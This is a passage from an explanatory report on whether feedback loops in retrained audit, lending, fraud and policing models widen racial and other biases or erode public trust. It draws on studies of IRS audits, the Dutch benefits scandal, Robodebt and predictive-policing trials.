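The programme puts honest people through an intensive audit, and it misses some evasion by high earners, who may hide income in ways that even a thorough examiner does not find. A model trained on the audit results will tend to underestimate that evasion. The sample had also been shrinking when Henderson and colleagues wrote, and there was pressure to cut it further.

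They asked whether one set of audits could both collect tax and estimate how much tax was missing across the whole population. Using random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for all taxpayers, they simulated several ways of choosing whom to audit each year and retraining the model on the results. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted debt collected a lot of money but gave substantially biased estimates of the missing tax. Choosing a small share of audits at random greatly reduced the bias but did not guarantee an unbiased estimate.

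Their own method gives that guarantee by making audits more likely for risky returns while giving every return some chance of being audited. In a simplified version, an agency sorts 10,000 returns into three groups by predicted debt and divides 100 audits among the groups in proportion to each group's average.

| Predicted debt | Returns | Average prediction | Audits | Returns each audit stands for |
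|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | $100 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Medium | 1,500 | $500 | 19 | 79 |
| High | 500 | $2,000 | 77 | 6.5 |

The agency chooses at random within each group and then weights each result by the number of returns it represents. Lenders reweight accepted loans in the same way, but the agency knows the selection probabilities exactly because it set them. The resulting estimate of missing tax is right on average even if the predictions are poor, but it is noisy because four audits represent 80% of taxpayers. If one of those four uncovered a debt of $5,000, the estimate would rise by $10 million. Setting a minimum number of audits for the low group reduces the noise but brings in less money.

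The method also makes selection harder to predict, since even a taxpayer with a low score might be audited. But a one-in-2,000 chance is too small to deter many people, so the agency would still depend on other checks for low-scoring taxpayers, such as comparing a return with the wages an employer has reported.

Henderson and colleagues reported that the IRS was using this and related research to improve how it selects audits, but that doesn't show what effect the changes had. The figures for the racial gap come mainly from tax year 2014, with similar results for other years between 2010 and 2018, so they can't show whether later changes have narrowed it. The IRS could find out by repeating both the low and the high estimate on recent returns, separately for people who do and don't claim the EITC. It should publish the target of each selection model alongside the results, because the gap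 might shrink only because the IRS audited fewer EITC claimants, even if the model still picked Black claimants more often than other claimants.

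## Testing whether bias grows over time

To find out whether a feedback loop is widening a racial gap like the one in American tax audits, an assessor can compare the model an organisation keeps retraining with a copy it leaves unchanged.

### The frozen-copy test

A lender can run this test alongside its normal business. Before the next retraining, it saves a complete copy of the model, including the code that turns applications into features. The lender never changes this frozen copy or uses it to make decisions. It continues to decide applications with the live model, which it retrains as usual. The lender also accepts a small share of applicants at random, on the same loan terms every year. Both models score these applicants when they apply, and the assessor later compares the scores with the loan outcomes.

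The assessor has to choose the measure of bias at the start. In this example, it is the gap between two groups in how often a model would refuse applicants who repay. Both models should refuse about the same share of applicants overall, because a stricter threshold can widen the gap by itself.

| | Good applicants refused in group A | Good applicants refused in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models at the start | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
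| Frozen copy after three years | 9% | 16% | 7 points |
| Retrained model after three years | 7% | 18% | 11 points |

The live model's gap has grown by 7 points. The frozen copy's gap has grown by 3, and retraining can't have caused that. The other 4 points come from retraining.

Scoring the same people with both models makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the random sample for the third year includes 850 good applicants from each group. If each model had its own sample of that size, the 4-point difference between the models would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so it could be due to chance. With one shared sample, only the applicants the models disagree about affect the difference. If the models disagree about one good applicant in 20, the margin falls to about 2 points. The 3-point rise in the frozen copy's gap is less certain, because it comes from comparing different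 applicants three years apart.

Retraining updates the model for changed conditions, but it also feeds back outcomes that the model's own decisions selected. A third copy, retrained only on the randomly accepted loans, helps to separate these effects. If its gap also reaches 11 points, any recent data would have widened the gap. If its gap stays near 7, the selected data are the more likely cause. The third copy will be trained on far fewer loans, so the assessor should compare it with a model trained on the same number of ordinary loans.

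A fraud team can run the same test if it investigates a random sample of payments, including some that the live model would have blocked.

### Loops that also reach the frozen copy

The frozen-copy test isolates the feedback loop through the training data, but not the loops through people and their records. If the live model's refusals push people in group B to expensive lenders and their credit files get worse, both models will score them on those worse files. The frozen copy's gap will then rise too, and the assessor may blame the economy for damage that the live model did.

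Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, propose a way to find these other loops. The firm adds a small random amount to each prediction before using it, then checks whether later predictions for the same people move with that amount. A strong correlation between this year's and next year's predictions proves nothing, since people's circumstances persist anyway. But the random amount is unrelated to anyone's circumstances, so it can affect a later prediction only through a loop. In the simplest case, the strength of the loop is

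γ = Cov(next prediction, noise) / Var(noise).

A γ of 0.2 means that raising today's prediction by one point raises the next one by 0.2 points. Small amounts of noise do little harm, but estimating γ with them requires many cases. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point and next year's predictions vary by 5 points for other reasons, a lender needs about 40,000 borrowers to estimate γ to within 0.05.

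Wager and colleagues tried the method on about 100,000 search-engine records to which they had added artificial feedback. The pilot therefore tested the method but did not measure a real loop. The method also shows only that predictions affect later predictions. To learn whether this effect increases bias, the assessor would have to estimate γ for each group and still follow the gap over time.

### Why a rising gap in the lender's records proves little

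Without a random sample, an assessor has only the lender's own records, and comparing groups' default rates in them is misleading. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's risk exactly and accepts everyone below 10%. If the accepted applicants have an average risk of 2% in group A and 8% in group B, their default rates will differ by 6 percentage points although the lender has made no errors. If safer members of B later find cheaper loans elsewhere, the gap will widen, again without any error.

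Coots and colleagues compared the returns on 79,251 loans that an American online lending platform made in 2019. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to each group should earn similar returns. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. The researchers traced these differences to risk estimates that were too low for Black borrowers and too high for women. Comparing default rates alone would not have revealed the underestimate for Black borrowers, because they did default more often and the model had allowed for only part of the difference. The profit test covers only people who received loans, so it can't show whether the platform wrongly refused anyone.

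Economic change can widen the gap in approvals just as a feedback loop would. Suppose many members of group B work in construction and a recession halts building work. More of them default, the retrained model rejects more applicants from B, and the gap widens every quarter. The recession may also start a real loop, because a lender that has stopped lending to B can't see that B has recovered. In that case, the frozen copy's errors should return to their old level after the recovery while the live model's errors about B remain, so the test has to continue past the recovery.

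Bias can also drift without a feedback loop. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on operations at American veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then ran the models on records up to 2023, leaving one version unchanged and updating another regularly. All 1.74 million operations came from past records, so the predictions could not affect any patient.

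The gaps still changed. In the pneumonia model, the accuracy gap between Black and white patients widened with or without updating. The gap between women and men widened in all three models when they were left unchanged. Updating brought that gap back to near its original size in the readmission model, slowed its growth in the model for deaths and made no difference in the pneumonia model. These updates only rescaled the predicted risks, so full retraining might have had different effects.

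The result also depended on the measure. In the unchanged pneumonia model, the gap in accuracy between the sexes grew, but the gap in calibration (how closely predicted risks match actual rates) shrank because the predictions for men had got worse. An assessor who chose the measure after seeing the results could report that bias had grown or that it had shrunk.

### Fair in training, unfair in use

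A model can pass a fairness test on its training data and fail it in use without any retraining. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, show how this happens when decisions affect outcomes. Let π be the chance that a person gets a loan, and let μ₀ and μ₁ be the chances of the outcome without and with it. The chance that an observer records the outcome is then

(1 − π)μ₀ + πμ₁.

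If the lender changes π, the recorded outcomes change even though the people are the same.

In their example, a model predicts which loan applicants will become homeowners. The applicants belong to two groups, one with more low-income members. In both groups, low-income applicants have a 30% chance of becoming homeowners without a loan and an 81% chance with one. At first, 30% of them get loans, so 45% become homeowners. The model predicts "no" for all of them and is right 55% of the time in each group. Loan officers then try to help the poorer group. If they approve 90% of its low-income applicants, 76% become homeowners, and a "no" is right only 24% of the time. The model now looks unfair because the lender's help has made its predictions for low-income applicants 31 points less accurate in the poorer group than in the other.

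The result holds only when the decision affects the outcome and the fairness measure uses the outcomes people actually had. A measure that ignores outcomes, such as the share of each group with a favourable prediction, doesn't change. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend measuring fairness by what would happen to each person under one fixed decision. The frozen-copy test does this by giving randomly accepted applicants the same terms every year, so their outcomes show whether they repay a loan on those terms.

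The proof assumes that people's features and their responses to a loan stay the same, and it compares one moment before deployment with one after. It shows how a gap can appear, but not whether the gap will keep growing.

### How far model-made labels can push a bias

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a limit on growth over many rounds. In their setting, each retraining adds m cases that people have labelled and k cases that the previous model has labelled. Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model exaggerates the bias in its training data. However often the developer retrains, the model's bias will on average never exceed the bias in the original human labels by more than

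(m + k)/m × δ.

Suppose that after many rounds the training data contain an excess bias b. The model adds up to δ, so its own labels have an excess of b + δ. These labels make up k/(m + k) of the data, and the human labels have no excess, so b = (b + δ) × k/(m + k). Solving this gives b = δk/m, so the model's own excess is δk/m + δ.

| Human labels per 1,000 new cases | Most the bias can exceed the original, if δ is 1 point |
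|---|---|
| 500 | 2 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 10 | 100 points |

With no new human labels there is no limit.

The size of δ depends on how the model chooses its labels. Suppose people have tagged two thirds of a set of photos of female health workers "nurse" and the rest "doctor", and nothing in the photos distinguishes the two. A model that always picks the more likely tag will tag every new photo "nurse". Once it has tagged as many photos as there were at the start, 83% of all the photos will be tagged "nurse". A model that assigns "nurse" at random to two thirds of the new photos keeps the share at 67%, but it is right about only 56% of the new photos, compared with 67% for the first model.

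Taori and Hashimoto also simulated such loops on images and text. A classifier of everyday images remained stable. Gender bias rose quickly in a model that identified people's roles in photos, where δ was large from the start. A text generator's output became more toxic.

The guarantee holds only if humans label a fair sample of all cases in every round and the mix of cases doesn't change. Ordinary fraud and lending records don't meet the first condition, because only selected cases get labels. The second fails if refused applicants stop applying, because that changes the mix. A firm that investigates a random sample every month comes much closer to meeting the conditions.

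Whether a bias grows can depend on chance. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports experiments that repeatedly trained language models on their own output. When a trait grew, the growth usually disappeared with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. In a version that trained on preferences between answers, the growth disappeared when each round started again from the initial model. An assessor should therefore retrain each version several times with different seeds, and ask whether the lender starts afresh each time or continues from the previous model.

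### Bias reversal

The loan officer in an earlier example approved only the strongest applicants from group B, and his records led a model to favour B. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. Suppose applicants with a certain credit file repay 85% of the time in both groups. Half of them interview well and repay 95% of the time, while the others repay 75% of the time. The officer requires a 70% chance of repayment from group A and 90% from group B, so he approves everyone in A but only those in B who interview well. The approved applicants repay 85% of the time in A and 95% in B. A model trained on their credit files and repayment records, without the interview results, predicts those same rates for all applicants with that file.

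In general, the model's prediction for a group with given features is

true average + average unrecorded advantage of those approved.

The second term is larger when the officer's standard is stricter. The same arithmetic applies to favouritism. If the officer had tried to help B by requiring 90% from A and only 70% from B, the model would favour A.

The theorem still assumes that the officer uses information missing from the data and that the model is trained on repayment rather than on his decisions. The result holds even if the officer makes random errors of judgement, provided they follow a suitable distribution. But if the law forbids the model to use group membership and the other features don't reveal it, the effect can be in either direction.

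Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theorem with records of more than 350,000 police searches in New York between 2008 and 2013. They removed some searches from the data to simulate different degrees of prejudice, and withheld the officers' stated reasons from the model. As the simulated prejudice against Black people increased, fewer of them ended up in the half of the model's ranking with the highest predicted risk of carrying contraband. When the model predicted the officers' decisions instead, more Black people ended up in the top half of its ranking as the simulated prejudice increased.

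Retraining may remove a reversed bias. If the lender drops the interviews and approves everyone in B with this file, it will find that 85% repay. Retraining will then correct the model's prediction of 95%, but the frozen copy will keep it. An assessor who compared only refusals could conclude that the retrained model was becoming biased against B, when it had only stopped overestimating how many of these applicants repay. The assessor should therefore also compare each model's predictions with the repayment rate in the random sample.

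### The Los Angeles trial

The best-known field evidence comes from policing. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomised trial that ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police from November 2011 to January 2013. Officers received a daily map of 20 small areas to patrol when they had time. The map came from either an algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random each day, and the officers didn't know which.

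| Share of arrests in the three divisions | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| White | 13.8% | 13.4% |

These shares pool the three divisions and cover about 5,400 arrests under each condition, after adjusting for an unequal number of days in one division. The differences are well within what chance would produce.

Inside the patrol areas, arrests nearly doubled, from 169 in the analysts' areas to 326 in the algorithm's. The algorithm picked places with more crime, and arrests per reported crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell in the third. Black people accounted for 49% of the arrests in the analysts' areas and 56% in the algorithm's. With so few arrests, that difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the algorithm may have had no effect on the racial makeup of arrests in the places where it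 sent officers, or a substantial one.

The trial also cannot show whether a bias would grow. Each division used the algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps on alternating days, and the algorithm and the analysts had access to the same crime reports. If patrols on Monday distorted the records, both of Tuesday's maps could reflect the distortion, and comparing them would not reveal it. A test for growth would have needed some divisions to use only the algorithm for a long time and others never to use it. The trial lasted at most 239 days in any division.

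The algorithm also learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, most of which victims report. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for a system trained on arrests or on offences that police choose whether to pursue. They counted arrests but not stops or searches, and they did not test whether arrests were already biased under both maps. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* reports that several of the researchers who first reported the trial, in a 2015 study, held a financial stake in PredPol. That study shares two authors with the analysis of arrests.

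### The Baltimore simulation

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) criticise the Los Angeles study for not examining where patrols concentrate after long use. They used real crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, starting in January 2019. They compared PredPol with two versions of traditional hot-spot mapping, one based on the past month's crimes and one on a longer history.

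Each day, the simulation sent officers where a method predicted crime. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, two had a 75% chance, and so on. Detected crimes went into the records used for the next day's prediction. The researchers tested eight settings, varying the number of officers (40 or 400), the type of crime (all crimes or only aggravated assault) and whether the records also included the 40% of crimes they assumed residents report.

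| Number of settings, out of eight, in which the gap widened | PredPol | Past month's crimes | Longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality among individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Black and white neighbourhoods, police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Black and white neighbourhoods, average share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Bias often grew, but not always. In most combinations of method and setting, bias measured by the average share of police did not grow. PredPol was usually the fairest method over the whole period, but its gaps grew fastest on most measures. A short trial could therefore make a method look fairest even if it would be the least fair after several years.

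The direction of the bias depended on the data. PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used records of all crimes.

This helps to explain the cases where the racial gap shrank, because in all of them one group of neighbourhoods had more police at the start while the trend shifted policing towards the other. Suppose Black neighbourhoods begin with 10 units more police and the difference shifts by 2 units a month towards white neighbourhoods. The gap shrinks for five months, reaches zero and then grows in the other direction. Semsar and colleagues measured the size of the gap without its direction, so a steady drift could look like improvement. An assessor should record which group is worse off and by how much.

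The simulation can't fully separate the effects of the feedback loop from those of real changes in crime. Semsar and colleagues did not extend it beyond 300 days because shifts in crime would make the cause of any trend harder to identify. Running a frozen copy of each method on the same crimes would have helped separate the two.

They also treated recorded crimes as all crimes, gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate and assumed that patrols don't prevent crime. The last assumption is doubtful. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, used variation in where a real system sent officers and found that their presence reduced serious property crime. If patrols prevent crime, there may be fewer offences to record where they go, which would weaken the loop.

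### Deployed lending and fraud models

No published study appears to have followed a deployed lending or fraud model through several retrainings, measuring bias the same way each time and using outcomes from a random sample. Coots and colleagues had unusually full access to a real lender, but their profit comparison covers only loans made in 2019. Davis and colleagues compared frozen and updated models over ten years, but their study had no feedback loop.

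The closest attempt in lending may be the monitoring of Upstart's model. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last of four reports by a law firm that examined the model under an agreement between Upstart and two advocacy groups. The firm found approval gaps that disadvantaged Black applicants, but it measured them without adjusting for creditworthiness, so they are not evidence of bias in the sense used here. Upstart also updated its model before the firm had finished analysing the previous version. An outside assessor can easily fall behind, so the lender itself should save a copy of every version, along with the random sample's applications and outcomes.

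Among public agencies, the records of the Dutch benefits model don't settle whether its bias grew either.

The table includes studies from earlier sections that bear on growth.

| Study | Type of evidence | What happened to the bias or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ensign and colleagues, urn model | Proof | Grew if crime rates differed; otherwise settled at a level set partly by chance |
| Mishler and Dalmasso | Proof and simulated example | Grew after one change in decisions |
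| Taori and Hashimoto | Proof and experiments on images and text | Stayed within a limit under the proof's conditions; grew in two of three experiments |
| Rambachan and Roth | Proof and simulation on real searches | Reversed |
| Pombal and colleagues, account opening | Simulation on real applications | Grew, though the starting gap is uncertain |
| Palit and colleagues, lending | Simulation | Shrank in approval rates; grew in applications |
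| Semsar and colleagues | Simulation on real crime records | Grew in some settings, shrank in others |
| Davis and colleagues | Real patient records, no loop | Grew, persisted or shrank, depending on the model and measure |
| Brantingham and colleagues | Randomised field trial | No difference found between the maps; growth not tested |
| Dutch benefits model | Official records of a deployed model | Persisted; growth not shown |
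| Coots and colleagues | Audit of a deployed lending model | Measured once |

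## Testing whether trust falls

People who feel wrongly accused may stop applying, ignore letters or move their money elsewhere, and each of these changes the data used to train the next model. To test whether a model has this effect, an assessor has to separate what people say about their trust, what they do, and how far staff rely on the model, because all three are called trust but can change in different directions.

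Survey answers don't enter the model's data, so a fall in stated trust can't close a feedback loop unless it changes what people do. Suppose an agency asks 100 honest claimants for documents, and 10 don't reply. If the agency records those claims as wrong, the next model learns from 10 false labels. If distrust then raises the number who don't reply from 10 to 20, the number of false labels doubles, and similar claimants get higher risk scores.

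Someone who stops applying or closes an account leaves no new records. If honest people leave more readily than dishonest ones, those who remain are riskier on average, and a retrained model will correctly rate them as riskier.

Staff complete a feedback loop when their trust in the model affects the labels they record. An investigator might check 100 flagged claims and find 20 clear frauds and 10 doubtful cases. If she trusts the model, she may record the doubtful cases as fraud, which raises the hit rate from 20% to 30% and gives her colleagues a reason to trust the model more. If she distrusts it, she may overrule it without recording why, and reweighting can then no longer correct for the missing outcomes.

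### Dutch trust before and after the benefits scandal

The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare-benefits scandal in January 2021. Kanne and Driessen (2021, *Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties*) surveyed 1,448 Dutch adults on 1 and 2 March, and 71% said the scandal had damaged their trust in government. Fewer said the same of the earthquakes caused by gas extraction in Groningen (51%) or the pandemic (36%).

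But the same survey found that 49% trusted ministers, up from 45% in February 2018, and 49% trusted members of parliament, up from 43%. Some respondents may have used the question about the scandal to express disapproval. It is also possible that the scandal reduced trust but the pandemic raised it by more, as it did in many countries in 2020.

Trust did fall later that year. By September, according to I&O Research (2021), the share of voters who trusted the government as a whole had dropped from 53% to 42%, and the share who trusted ministers from 49% to 32%. The drop followed the scandal's main revelations, but the parties were also struggling to form a new cabinet and the pandemic continued, so the two surveys can't separate the effects of these events.

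The tax authority's own yearly survey is more useful because it started long before the scandal and covers several groups. Belastingdienst's *Fiscale Monitor 2025* (2025) gives respondents' grades for the authority's general performance, on a scale from 1 to 10 where any grade below 6 is a fail.

| Year | Private taxpayers, average grade | Private taxpayers who gave a fail | Tax advisers, average grade |
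|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6.60 | 20% | 6.51 |
| 2020 | 6.45 | 22% | 6.58 |
| 2021 | 6.08 | 31% | 6.62 |
| 2022 | 6.12 | 30% | 6.45 |
| 2023 | 5.92 | 32% | 6.43 |
| 2024 | 6.24 | 28% | 6.81 |
| 2025 | 6.44 | 21% | 6.87 |

Private taxpayers' opinion of the authority dropped sharply between 2020 and 2021, while the opinion of tax advisers, who deal with it constantly, hardly changed. A general decline in service should have affected both groups. The timing and the difference between the groups are therefore consistent with the scandal having caused the drop, although private taxpayers may also have been reacting to other events that year.

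The survey found no matching fall in people's stated willingness to pay. An index of private taxpayers' belief that paying tax is right stayed between 4.0 and 4.2 on a five-point scale from 2021 to 2025. The share who felt they were contributing something when they paid tax was 38% in 2020 and 39% in 2021. A separate index of trust in the authority fell from 3.2 in 2021 to 3.0 in 2025, although the average grade rose over that period. The authority changed some of the questions in 2025 but says this does not fully explain the latest drop.

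None of these figures isolates the model's effect on trust, because the public learned at about the same time that the authority had used nationality to select people, demanded ruinous repayments and failed to put things right. In Kanne and Driessen's survey, 59% of those who wanted further consequences said that government should become more humane. EenVandaag, a Dutch current-affairs programme, polled 25,000 members of its opinion panel just after the cabinet resigned, and 64% had little confidence that the promised remedies would help. These answers concern the penalties and the handling of complaints at least as much as the way the authority chose whom to check.

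The agency might be able to run a better test with its records by comparing people who scored just above the monthly cutoff for checks with those just below it, as with a lender's threshold. If those just above it later applied for benefits less often, the check would be the likely cause. To learn whether it mattered that a model had selected them, the agency would also need to follow people it had selected at random for the same check.

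### A scandal without a learning model

Australia's Robodebt scheme, often mentioned alongside the Dutch case, used income averaging rather than a learning model. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits.

A person might earn A$26,000 in six months of work and correctly report no income during six months on benefits. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight of the year, so the scheme treats 13 correct reports as false and calculates a debt. The government later accepted that the method was unlawful.

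Robodebt applied the same arithmetic however many people successfully disputed their debts, so its false debts couldn't train it to raise more. Any loss of trust came from the calculation itself, from making people disprove debts they didn't owe, and from the way officials pursued them. Robodebt is evidence that automated accusations do harm, but not evidence of a feedback loop through training data.

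### What taxpayers do after an audit

Tax records show what people do after an authority has suspected them. In *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* (2019), Beer, Kasper and colleagues followed 2,453 self-employed Americans whose 2007 tax returns the IRS, the US tax authority, had audited. They compared this group with similar people from a pool of 6,922 unaudited taxpayers, matched on IRS risk score, income and business profitability.

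Overall, the audits raised the income people reported a year later by 12 to 16%, but the effect depended on what the audit found. Compared with their matches, people who had to pay more tax reported about 64% more income after one year and 44% more after three, while those who owed no extra tax reported about 15% less after one year and 21% less after three.

Beer and colleagues mention lost trust as a possible cause, but their data can't confirm that honest people felt insulted and stopped cooperating. Some people whose audit found nothing had evaded tax, and may have learned that the IRS would not notice. Others may have assumed that a second audit was unlikely so soon after the first. Psychologists call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers' belief that two shells never land in the same place.

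The comparison also has a weakness, because matching makes two taxpayers alike only in their recorded features. The audited taxpayer was checked and nothing was found, but his match may be equally honest or may be an evader who was never audited. The two could therefore have reported different incomes later even without the audit.

Gemmell and Ratto (2012), in *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits*, found a similar pattern in Britain, where the tax authority had chosen people for audit at random. Those found compliant complied less afterwards, and those found noncompliant complied more. The random selection makes the overall effect of an audit credible, but whether a person was found compliant was not random. The two studies used different designs and found similar patterns, but neither establishes the cause.

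Surveys of American taxpayers count against the explanation that they felt insulted. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, describes a survey of 2,729 self-employed people, about half of whom the IRS had audited. Among those audited, people whose tax stayed the same had the most favourable attitudes, ahead even of those who received a refund, and rated the fairness of the tax system highest. People who owed money after the audit were angrier and trusted the IRS less.

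These people were not in Beer and colleagues' study, and nobody had asked them about their attitudes before the audit. Still, if people whom an audit clears tend to think well of the system but report less income, lost trust is probably not the main reason for the drop. More likely, they have learned something about what audits miss. An assessor who treated lower reported income as a measure of distrust would be wrong about the cause.

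Nearly 39% of the audited people in that survey did not know they had been audited, mostly because the IRS had contacted them only by letter. A later study by the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2019), an independent office within the IRS, found that audited taxpayers felt more fear and anger towards the IRS than other taxpayers did. Those audited by mail also thought the process was less fair than those who had met an examiner did.

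The form of the audit also affects behaviour. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, studied about 380,000 self-employed taxpayers. About 3,000 of them had their 2014 return audited face to face, and almost 14,000 had it audited by mail. Among those whose audit began before they had filed their next return, reported tax rose by an average of 42% over the next two years if the audit was face to face, but fell by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second if it was by mail.

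Mail audits that started later raised reported tax by 26%, so impersonal treatment alone doesn't explain the earlier fall, and the researchers have not found the reason. They compared audited people with others who had similar risk scores, so the differences reflect the audit and how the IRS conducted it. The comparison doesn't measure how people react to being selected by a model, and few taxpayers would know that a model had selected them.

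### When claimants withdraw

The clearest evidence of withdrawal comes from mail audits of people who claim the EITC, the American tax credit for low-income workers. The IRS audits only some of the returns with a given risk score, and which ones it audits depends partly on chance, such as how many returns arrive at that point in the season. *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) uses this variation to compare about 510,000 audited returns with 981,000 similar ones that were flagged as risky but not audited.

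A year later, about 65% of the unaudited taxpayers claimed the credit. The audits had reduced the rate among audited taxpayers by roughly 30 percentage points. Between half and two thirds of this fall came from people who no longer filed a tax return. Their average refund dropped by $1,700 to $1,800 that year.

Some of these people were never entitled to the credit, and the IRS would regard their withdrawal as a success. But the IRS refused the whole credit in more than 90% of the audits, and in slightly more than half of all audits it did so because the letter never arrived or the taxpayer didn't reply. After a refusal, people have to file an extra form before they can claim again, and the IRS bans some of them for two or ten years.

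Even taxpayers whose claims the IRS approved after an audit were roughly 10 percentage points less likely to claim again. This is the best sign that the audit itself discourages eligible people, although those who passed may have differed from the comparison group. Among people whose audit letter never arrived, the share claiming fell by about 25 percentage points. They may not have known about the audit, but the IRS had held back their refund. The loss of money must therefore explain much of the drop in claims, whatever people felt about the IRS.

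The study also found that the taxpayers with the highest predicted chance of an audit were the most likely to keep claiming. If that prediction tracks real errors, the audits mainly drive away people at lower risk. Suppose 1,000 lower-risk people and 1,000 higher-risk people claim a credit, and 20% of the first group's claims and 50% of the second group's are wrong. The overall error rate is 35%. If 400 of the lower-risk and 200 of the higher-risk claimants withdraw, it rises to about 37%, although nobody has become less honest. A manager could take this increase as proof that the agency needs more audits.

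After an audit, another taxpayer was also 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to claim the audited person's children, so some records moved to another return instead of disappearing. If a model used past claims to estimate who lives with whom, its data would partly reflect the audit's effects. Guyton and colleagues did not test whether these changes to the records made later risk scores less accurate.

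### Customers whose payments a bank blocks

A blocked customer can use another card within seconds, so people should find it easier to stop using a card than to withdraw from the tax system. Suppose travellers make 1,000 payments, of which 20 (2%) are fraudulent. The issuer's model blocks some of the genuine ones, and customers move 300 genuine payments to a rival card, while the fraudsters keep trying. The issuer now sees 20 frauds in 700 payments (2.9%), so it retrains the model and blocks travellers more often.

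Published measurements of this response are hard to find. A survey that asks people whether they would change cards after a wrongly blocked payment measures intention rather than behaviour. Comparing blocked customers with all others does not isolate the effect of the block, because people who travel or make unusual purchases may change cards more often anyway.

An issuer could measure how customers respond to a blocked payment by deciding at random whether to block payments that score close to its threshold. If it assigned 10,000 customers to each group, and six months later 80% of customers whose payments went through still used the card, compared with 76% of those whose payments were blocked, the gap would be far larger than chance would produce. It should compare everyone in the two groups, not only customers with genuine payments, because it can't reliably tell which of the blocked payments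 were genuine.

To separate the effect of the model's mistakes from the effect of how the bank handles them, the bank could also vary how customers release a blocked payment. Some would get a text message and could release the payment at once, while others would have to phone. If only those who had to phone left, the bank could keep most of them by texting them instead, without changing the model.

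### Warnings that defeat themselves

Staff may lose confidence in a model when acting on its predictions prevents the defaults it predicted. Suppose the bank that phones high-risk borrowers to offer lower instalments has a model that gives 2,000 of them a 30% chance of default, and the calls halve that risk. The model predicted 600 defaults, but only 300 occur. A manager who sees only those two numbers will conclude that the model overestimates risk, and may stop the calls.

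Retraining can lead to the same mistake even if no manager makes it. Fybish and Susnjak explain that a model that learns from successful interventions will underestimate the risk for people who don't receive one. The bank's next model predicts a 15% default rate for borrowers like those it phoned. If the bank phones only borrowers whose predicted rate is above 20%, it phones none of this group, and 30% of them default. The following model predicts 30% again, and the bank resumes its calls.

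Fybish and Susnjak give pandemic forecasts as an example of how the public can lose trust in this way. If a forecast of many deaths leads a government to impose restrictions that work, people may decide the forecast was wrong and pay less attention to the next one. Their review describes the mechanism but does not measure how much trust such forecasts lose.

The bank can prevent this misunderstanding of an accurate model by recording who received a call and leaving a random group without one. If it doesn't phone 200 of the 2,000 borrowers, about 60 of them (30%) will default, as predicted, compared with about 270 (15%) of the 1,800 it phones. This would show both that the model is accurate and that the calls reduce defaults. But the test also causes about 30 defaults that calls would have prevented, and Fybish and Susnjak note that withholding help to gather data raises ethical problems.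 A bank that has already phoned some borrowers and not others for unrelated reasons, such as a staff shortage, should check those records before running a test.

Self-fulfilling predictions, by contrast, can lead staff to trust a model more than they should. Staff trust or distrust is therefore poor evidence of a model's accuracy unless someone has checked what happens without the intervention.

### The cost of distrusting honest people

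An institution that wrongly distrusts someone harms that person even if nobody's behaviour changes. In *Humble Machines*, Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022) argue that organisations count the money they lose by trusting the wrong people but overlook the harm of turning away people who deserved trust. They believe this imbalance helps explain why much of the public distrusts automated decisions.

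On this argument, the more an organisation fears losses, the stricter its threshold, and the more trustworthy people it rejects. A very strict threshold can also make decisions depend on weak signals, such as a missing signature. If staff already believe that many claimants cheat, they take a large number of flagged cases as confirmation and see no reason to look for mistakes. Other organisations may then use the rejection or its consequences against the people turned away, as when a landlord or an employer checks a credit score.

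Counting a cost for mistaken distrust changes which loans a lender approves. The lender that breaks even at an 85% chance of repayment earns a margin of 17.65 on each repaid loan of 100. If it also counts a cost of 5 whenever it refuses someone who would have repaid, the threshold falls to 100/122.65, or 81.5%. At a cost of 20, it falls to 72.6%. No data set contains the right figure, so the lender has to choose one and defend it, and leaving the cost out amounts to choosing zero.

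Knowles and colleagues suggest looking for other evidence about people whom the usual features describe poorly, referring uncertain cases to staff, and sometimes trusting randomly chosen borderline applicants to see how they respond.

The moral part of this argument is stronger than the psychological part. Knowles and colleagues support their explanation of public distrust with well-known scandals and research on human relationships, but do not test it. In one of their examples, faulty accounting software reported missing money, and the British Post Office prosecuted more than 700 people who ran its branches. Like Robodebt, that case involved no learning model. The American audit survey also suggests that people can have a good opinion of the authority after a check if it clears them. Resentment may therefore depend more on penalties and on how hard it is to correct a mistake than on suspicion.

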